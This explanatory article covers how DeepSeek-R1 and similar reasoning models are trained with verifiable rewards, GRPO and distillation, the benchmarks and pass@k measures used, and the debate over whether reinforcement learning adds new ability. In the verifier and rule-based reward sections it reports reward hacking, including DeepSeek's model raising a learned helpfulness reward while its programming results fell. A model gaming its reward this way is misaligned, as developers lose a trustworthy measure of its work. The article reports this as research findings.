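# Training reasoning models on synthetic data: the DeepSeek-R1 approach and its transfer to medicine and other specialised fields

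## What are reasoning models and synthetic reasoning data?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working at length before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Synthetic reasoning data is training material in which a model wrote some or all of the questions, traces or answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek brought the two together in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. DeepSeek had a model attempt problems with answers that a program could check, rewarded the correct attempts, and then used text from the resulting model to train smaller ones. The method depends on such problems, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming but much scarcer in medicine and most other fields. How much those fields benefit from it is still disputed.

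### How a language model comes to reason

Training starts with pretraining. A neural network with random parameters (adjustable settings) processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts each token better from the ones before it. The result is a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1's base model has 671 billion parameters and that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

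Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, training raises the quantity

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token number $t$, given the prompt and the response so far. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out, this is the pretraining objective again, applied to chosen examples. Every token in the response counts equally, so the quality of the examples matters a great deal. DeepSeek's complaint about human-written solutions is that they often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model would need to imitate.

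In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts, so it needs no example responses to copy. Training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead scores each attempt by checking its answer.

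This training has its most visible effect on the reasoning trace. R1 writes its trace between two markers, then gives the user a short solution. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a longer trace means more computation, and each written step becomes input for the next.

### Why a checkable answer is useful

A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. For a mathematics problem, it can be a few lines of code that compare the final expression with a reference answer and return 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it runs the submitted code on test cases. Checking answers this way takes little enough compute to repeat millions of times. It is also harder to exploit than a learned reward model, whose errors can let the model being trained score well without doing the task (reward hacking). DeepSeek therefore avoided learned reward models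 for its reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics problems because their correctness is hard to determine. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) read 50 reasoning traces that ended in correct answers to school mathematics problems and found that two had reached them by coincidence. This problem is worse with multiple-choice questions, since a random guess among four options is correct a quarter of the time.

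One alternative is to give feedback on each step (process supervision) instead of only on the final result (outcome supervision). *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found that process supervision worked significantly better on competition mathematics. But it required 800,000 human labels of individual steps, whereas a program can compare a final numerical answer with the correct one without any such labels.

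### Distillation and rejection sampling

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the form most relevant to R1, the teacher generates reasoning traces and answers, and the student is trained on them with ordinary SFT. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models this way, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In another form, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token.

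Teacher models make mistakes, so developers filter their responses. In rejection sampling, a model writes several responses to each question, and developers keep only those that pass a check. If the verifier accepts three of eight responses, those three go into the training set. In the formula above, this amounts to multiplying by 1 when the answer is correct and by 0 when it is wrong.

Fine-tuning on responses selected by rejection sampling is close to reinforcement learning, but differs in two ways. First, rejection sampling usually draws its responses once from a fixed model, while reinforcement learning keeps drawing new ones as the model changes. Second, the rejected responses are not used in training, whereas GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, scores each answer against the others for the same question and makes the below-average ones less probable.

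### What counts as synthetic

Here is one of DeepSeek's published training examples, with the question paraphrased and the trace cut down from several pages:

| Part | Content | Who wrote it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Positive numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ add up to 17. Let $S_n$ be the smallest possible value of the sum of $\sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$ for $k = 1$ to $n$. For which $n$ is $S_n$ a whole number? | A person, for a competition |
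| Reasoning trace | Each term looks like the long side of a right-angled triangle. The minimum comes out as $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps." The steps hold. If the root is a whole number $m$, then $(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$, so the factors are 1 and 289, and $n^2 = 144$. | A model |
| Answer | 12, after a tidy written solution | A model |

"Synthetic data" has at least three meanings, and this example shows one of them, traces written by a model for questions written by people. The question has a trusted answer, so a program can discard traces that reach a different one. DeepSeek's mathematics examples, roughly 395,000 of the 800,000, are of this kind, and their questions come from competitions held before 2023.

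Model-written questions help when there are too few human-written problems. No examiner has supplied their answers, so correctness has to be established another way, such as by using a second model or building puzzles that code can solve. Any error in a question or its answer key then enters the training data.

A model also writes reasoning traces during its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. These traces are synthetic text too, but they are by-products of training, used only to update the model. To build a dataset that can teach a different model, developers have to save these traces or sample new ones from the trained model, then filter them.

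### From prompting to R1

The modern history of reasoning models starts with chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues, then at Google, described in 2022. They put a handful of solved examples before a question. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples gave only questions and answers, the model answered 27. When the examples also showed the steps, the model wrote out its own steps and correctly answered 9.

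"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" included two control experiments. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning, and in the other it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Neither did better than ordinary prompting, so the gain from reasoning before answering can't be explained by extra tokens alone or by better recall of knowledge from pretraining. At the time, the benefit appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Distillation has since enabled much smaller models to produce useful reasoning traces.

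Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned the traces into training data. Their loop ran as follows:

1. Starting from about ten worked examples, a model writes a trace and an answer for every question in a large set.
2. Where the answer is wrong, the model gets the correct answer as a hint and writes a new trace that leads to it.
3. The researchers keep the traces that reach the correct answer, remove the hints, and fine-tune the original model on the result.
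4. The improved model starts the next round.

Without the hints, the loop stalls because problems that the model never solves never enter the training set. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. The same model scored 12.5 points lower when trained to give answers without traces. Zelikman and colleagues also showed that, without the hints, their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their method already contains most of the logic of R1, on a small scale and with short traces.

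OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought. On a hard high-school mathematics competition, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI did not explain the training in detail, and it showed users a summary instead of the raw traces, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. As a result, outsiders could not repeat the method or easily distil the model.

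R1 followed four months later with downloadable weights (the trained parameters) and a paper describing the method, which *Nature* later published. It scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for o1's December version. According to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025), R1 was the first open-weights model to reach second place in the firm's ranking. The best models have improved faster since reasoning models arrived. The research group Epoch AI estimates that they gain 14 points a year on its index of general capability, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

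R1 is now well behind the best models. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* page lists the January release at 139 points, 135th among 247 models, while the best model has 173. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### The general benchmarks

Six tests come up repeatedly in research on R1 and its successors. DeepSeek reported the scores below itself. DeepSeek-V3 is the company's ordinary chat model from December 2024, built on the same base model as R1.

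| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Easier competition mathematics | 90.2 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | Obeying explicit instructions | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA | Recalling obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 |

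AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The 2025 set has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points and small differences between models mean little. MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from an older collection called MATH. OpenAI wrote in September 2024, before R1 was released, that MATH no longer separated the best models.

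GPQA has 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts reached 34% with more than half an hour of web access per question, and experts reached 65%. Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts did not. This selection rule gives those expert annotators a score of 100% on Diamond, so the 65% often quoted as the human score on Diamond can't be right for them.

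*LiveCodeBench* (2024) keeps adding new contest problems to guard against contamination, which occurs when training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Each score therefore applies only to problems from a particular period (August 2024 to January 2025 for R1). The older tests lack this protection. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared any run of ten words with a test question, but it acknowledges that this cannot catch paraphrases.

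*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Its roughly 500 prompts contain instructions that a program can check without human judges, such as a minimum word count. IFEval is the only test in the table on which R1 does worse than V3.

SimpleQA tests how well a model remembers facts. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected short questions with a single indisputable answer, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010, and graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Some of the reference answers turned out to be wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 cleaner questions.

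### Pass@1 and pass@k

Models give different answers on different tries, so a score needs a rule about attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. DeepSeek estimated it for AIME by taking 64 responses to each problem and averaging. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n$ attempts per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging this over all problems:

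$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. If a model gets 3 of 10 attempts right on a problem, its pass@1 is 30%. For pass@5, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the result is $1 - 21/252$, or about 92%. The gap can also be large in practice. Chen and colleagues' Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

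The two measures can also rank models differently. For example, two models might each attempt the same two problems ten times. The first model gets five attempts right on each problem, while the second gets all ten right on one problem and none on the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@5 is above 99% for the first model and still 50% for the second. Researchers therefore compare pass@k before and after training to see whether a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before, or has only become more reliable on those it could already solve occasionally.

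## How did reinforcement learning teach DeepSeek's model to reason?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind the V3 chat model, without showing it any worked solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company hypothesised that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would try. The absence of worked solutions makes R1-Zero a fairly clean test of what reinforcement learning does by itself. Researchers still disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or only draws out existing ones.

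DeepSeek put each question inside a short template. The template described an assistant that thinks through a problem before answering, and it specified the markers to put around the thinking and the answer. DeepSeek left out any advice on how to think, such as checking results or trying a second method, to see which habits the model would develop without being told to.

### How GRPO works

In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model in training. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares the outputs that the policy writes for the same question. Training maximises

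$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

where

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},\qquad D_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-1$$

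The symbols mean the following:

- $q$ is a question from the training set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and the outputs written for them.
- $G$ is the size of the group (16 for R1-Zero), and $o_i$ is output number $i$, meaning the trace together with the answer.
- $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the current model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that output. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote it, and $\rho_i$ is the ratio of the two probabilities.
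- $r_i$ is the reward for output $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, or how far the reward lies above or below the group's mean, measured in standard deviations.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the range within which the clip function holds the ratio.
- $D_i$ is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ is the weight of that penalty.

The ratio is needed because DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 outputs at a time, then split them into 16 batches of 512 and updated the model once per batch. By the sixteenth update, the model differed slightly from the one that wrote the outputs, and the ratio corrects for this.

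Clipping keeps any one batch from changing the model too much. Once a good output's ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$, making the output still more probable does not raise the training objective any further. For the first round of reinforcement learning on R1 itself, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, a very loose limit. It found that a low value stopped the model from learning from many tokens, while a high one could make training unstable.

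The drift penalty was light too, with $\beta$ set to 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to the base model.

### One group of answers

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one has $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$. Positive advantages make the correct answers more likely, negative ones make the wrong answers less likely, and the 16 advantages add up to zero.

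Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so when an output is correct, training reinforces a pointless detour as strongly as the step that solved the problem. Useful steps are reinforced more overall only because, over millions of outputs, they appear more often in the correct ones.

The size of the push depends on how many of the 16 answers are right:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
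| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

If only one of the 16 answers is right, training strongly reinforces it. But if all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing about correctness from that group.

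This is why problem difficulty matters. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, 99% of its groups will contain both right and wrong answers. That share falls to about 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to less than 2% at a success rate of 0.1%. Problems that the model almost always solves waste computation in the same way. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that, for an equal number of attempts, medium-difficulty problems gave the best average results in all three of its model settings.

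### Why DeepSeek did not use PPO

The usual alternative is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which is widely used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. PPO uses a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward will follow a partly written output, instead of comparing answers within a group. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. The reward is also hard to predict when reasoning traces are long, because the policy may later retract what it has written. And PPO normally applies its drift penalty at every token, which can discourage long outputs.

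DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on the MATH problems, using a smaller model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of its settings was left at the common default, but nearly as well after tuning. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it takes less computing power and needs less adjustment.

### Rewards from fixed rules

R1-Zero's reward is the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward comes from the verifier. The model gets the format reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

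DeepSeek wanted to avoid reward hacking, as well as the complexity that learned reward models add and the resources needed to retrain them. It later saw reward hacking when it trained with a learned reward for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell.

Rule-based grading still rewards lucky guesses. Random guessing on a question with four options gets about 4 of 16 answers right, as in the example above, and GRPO gives each of those an advantage of +1.73. This noise should mostly cancel out over many groups, but it makes multiple-choice questions less useful for training than questions with open numerical answers.

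### The problems and the training run

*DeepSeek-R1* lists about 80,000 reasoning prompts, all in Chinese or English:

| Type | Prompts | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition problems, from regional contests to international olympiads |
| Code | 17,000 | Programming contest problems and bug fixing |
| STEM | 22,000 | Multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options |
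| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers, ciphers, number puzzles and deduction puzzles, some of them generated by code |

Almost half of the STEM questions are on chemistry, and only 7.3%, or about 1,600, fall under "other topics", which include health and medicine. So the model had very little practice on medical questions at this stage.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, or about 333,000 questions in total. That is roughly four passes through a set of 80,000, but the paper gives 1.6 passes, so the listed prompts may not be exactly the set that R1-Zero trained on. DeepSeek capped outputs at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the limit, after which both accuracy and output length jumped.

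Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the easier problems soon levelled off at 90–95%, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

R1-Zero also scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, higher than the finished R1. But it scored only 46.6% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, and its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. R1's later training stages corrected much of this.

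The outputs grew steadily longer during training, although the reward had no term for length. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one trace, the model interrupted its work on an equation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again.

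These counts are weaker evidence than the accuracy scores. Longer outputs contain more of most words, and the spike in "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit. A reflective word also doesn't prove that the model found an error.

### What the training cost

DeepSeek ran R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same number for about 80 hours. It priced each chip at $2 an hour:

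| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 total excludes the cost of the base model and of DeepSeek's preparatory experiments, which used a smaller model on different chips. It covers only the cost of adding reasoning to a very capable model that already existed.

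### New ability or existing ability?

*DeepSeek-R1* describes self-checking and reflection as behaviours that emerged during reinforcement learning. But it also says that V3-Base's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning can then find and strengthen. The rise in pass@1 on AIME doesn't show whether the model gained new abilities or became more consistent at solving problems it could already sometimes solve.

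Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

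In a separate run, they followed a 7-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, through training. Its scores on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on were:

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, yet about 40 fewer problems were within its reach in 256 attempts.

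Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 out of 25. On AIME, after the researchers removed the easily guessed questions, it had one for 5 out of 6. The pattern was the same for programming problems, where guessing is hardly possible because the code has to pass every test.

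They also found that on AIME 2024, one model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of the 30 problems, all of which were among the 23 its base model could solve. The base model also gave high probability to traces the trained model had written, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. If these results hold generally, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, while learning from a stronger teacher lets it solve new ones.

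Later measurements mostly agree. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model 200 attempts at each of 300 questions. Reinforcement learning raised the share it normally answered correctly from 55.0% to 69.7%, but lowered the share it answered correctly at least once from 96.0% to 82.7%. In a second pair of models, the latter share barely changed. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) used majority votes instead. On MATH-500, training raised average accuracy from 71.0% to 76.2%, but the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts fell slightly, from 82.6% to 82.2%. On AIME 2024, both measures improved.

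"Within reach" is a generous standard, because a base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Training that makes those rare successes reliable gives most users the ability they wanted.

### What a falling pass@k can hide

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that standard training lowers pass@256 even when the model is learning to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. In their run, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks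 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. (Their simplified reward gives each wrong answer −1, so eight failures can still change the model, whereas in GRPO they cannot.) They also found that ordinary training enabled the model to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

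The experiment with failed problems is the better evidence of the two, though some of the newly solvable problems may just reflect luck in the first round. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time. An overall rise in pass@256 is harder to explain by luck. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly concludes that models learn some hard problems but that forgetting easy ones masks the gain.

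Another reply is that Yue and colleagues studied training that was too short. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) argued this, reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning produced models that could solve problems their starting models failed however many attempts they were given. The run in the table above produced about 460,000 outputs, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. It also repeated the same 2,000 problems nearly 30 times, which seems likely to narrow the range of a model's outputs.

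*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers some evidence that the length of training matters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the score at the largest number of attempts fell sharply during the first pass through the data, then rose slowly along with pass@1. A study that stopped after the first pass would have measured this score at its lowest. But the score may never rise above its starting level, and the run by Yue and colleagues shows no recovery.

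### Training on puzzles, testing on mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, kept mathematics out of the training altogether. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions, and trained it only on four kinds of logic puzzle. The base model almost never solved the puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had little to work with. They therefore first fine-tuned it on correct puzzle traces from a DeepSeek reasoning model. Then they tested it on 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems with 32 attempts each:

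| Training so far | Pass@32 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16% |
| Fine-tuning on puzzle traces | 23% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 29% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 36% |

The novelty bonus is an extra reward for correct solutions that the fine-tuned model would have been unlikely to write. Without it, reinforcement learning led the model to write longer chains of calculation and checking, but cut its tentative hypotheses by 70% and its backtracking by 80%. The bonus restored much of both. The loss of variety therefore seems to result at least partly from what developers choose to reward.

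This design rules out that the model learned new mathematics during the extra training, but it is less conclusive about whether the model gained new ability. The first seven points came from a stronger teacher, and ordinary reinforcement learning added only six problems. Thirty-two attempts is also few, since the crossovers in the experiments by Yue and colleagues often took more. The fine-tuned model also wrote far longer traces than the original, so it did more computation on each attempt.

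### Gains from random rewards

A stranger result came from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose as follows:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
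| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards did not help Llama (Meta's models) or OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI), and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to its habit of reasoning in Python code without running it. Before reinforcement learning, the model did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training, even with useless rewards, it reasoned in code over 90% of the time.

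*Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares three competing explanations for the effect of random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012. Clipping therefore restricts increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, so random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

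*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead points to contamination. The Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also points to contamination, and identifies network layers that it links to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers.

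The third explanation is the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calculates that the clipping effect is too small to act as a learning signal, finds gains in models outside the Qwen family, and argues that its training questions were not among Qwen's listed sources. That last point doesn't rule out memorisation of MATH-500, where the evidence of memorisation was found. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens while keeping the rewards random. In Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem.

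These experiments show that a large gain on an old benchmark, in one model family, is poor evidence that training taught the model anything. Many of the studies on both sides of this dispute rely on Qwen models. Correct rewards still had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which postdates all the models, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### How pretraining sets the limits

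For most models, people outside the developer don't know what the pretraining data contained, so they can't be sure what counts as new to the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (a different Yue), avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems. They controlled how many arithmetic operations each problem needed, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

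The models first learned problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The models could only occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, and training on these raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, both on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

A second experiment varied the setting of the stories instead of their difficulty. Reinforcement learning could not transfer the skill to a setting that made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. It could when simple examples from the setting made up 1%, even for problems with 20 operations.

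This plausibly reconciles the earlier results. Yue and colleagues mostly tested ordinary mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, and found that models became more reliable but did not solve a wider range of problems. Studies that report new abilities tend to use problems just beyond what the model can already do. Still, a 100-million-parameter model trained only on arithmetic stories is very different from V3-Base, and the 1% threshold may not hold elsewhere.

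Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no single answer, because it depends on two properties of the starting model: whether it can carry out each step a problem needs, and whether it ever puts the steps together into a full solution. This gives three cases:

- If the model can do both, reinforcement learning makes the full solutions more frequent.
- If it can do the steps but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned two functions separately and then, through reinforcement learning, learned to apply one to the result of the other.
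- If it lacks some of the steps, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward.

In Qu's tests on three small models, the middle case proved fragile. Some models could do every step reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. As in GRPO's all-wrong groups, there was no success to reinforce. Giving the models a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps before this training was enough for them to start learning.

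Work on larger models also suggests that much of what looks new after reinforcement learning was already present in the base model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that reasoning training mainly teaches them when to do so. In one case, starting the answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

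Studies of what happens inside the network have produced conflicting results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model favours but does not change its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found 13 internal features that appeared only after training. But the ones it describes respond to things like the phrase that introduces the final answer or the opening of a structured solution, so they could reflect habits of presentation as much as new reasoning.

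None of these experiments used a model close to R1-Zero's size, so they don't show how much of its improvement on AIME came from new ability. They do suggest that reinforcement learning will struggle when a medical question depends on a fact the base model never learned, because sampling more answers will mostly produce more wrong ones. Qu recommends supplying the missing knowledge first, through further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or distillation.

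## How did DeepSeek make and use its synthetic data?

R1-Zero solved hard problems, but it made a poor product. Its traces were difficult to follow, and after thousands of tokens of reasoning it gave the user only a bare answer. DeepSeek therefore used it mainly as a source of text. The company edited some of R1-Zero's correct traces into readable examples, trained a fresh copy of the base model on them, and improved that copy with reinforcement learning. It then had the improved copy write several hundred thousand examples for the next model. DeepSeek calls the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3:

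| Model | Starts from | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning only |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of edited traces from R1-Zero |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on 804,745 examples, most of them from Dev2 |
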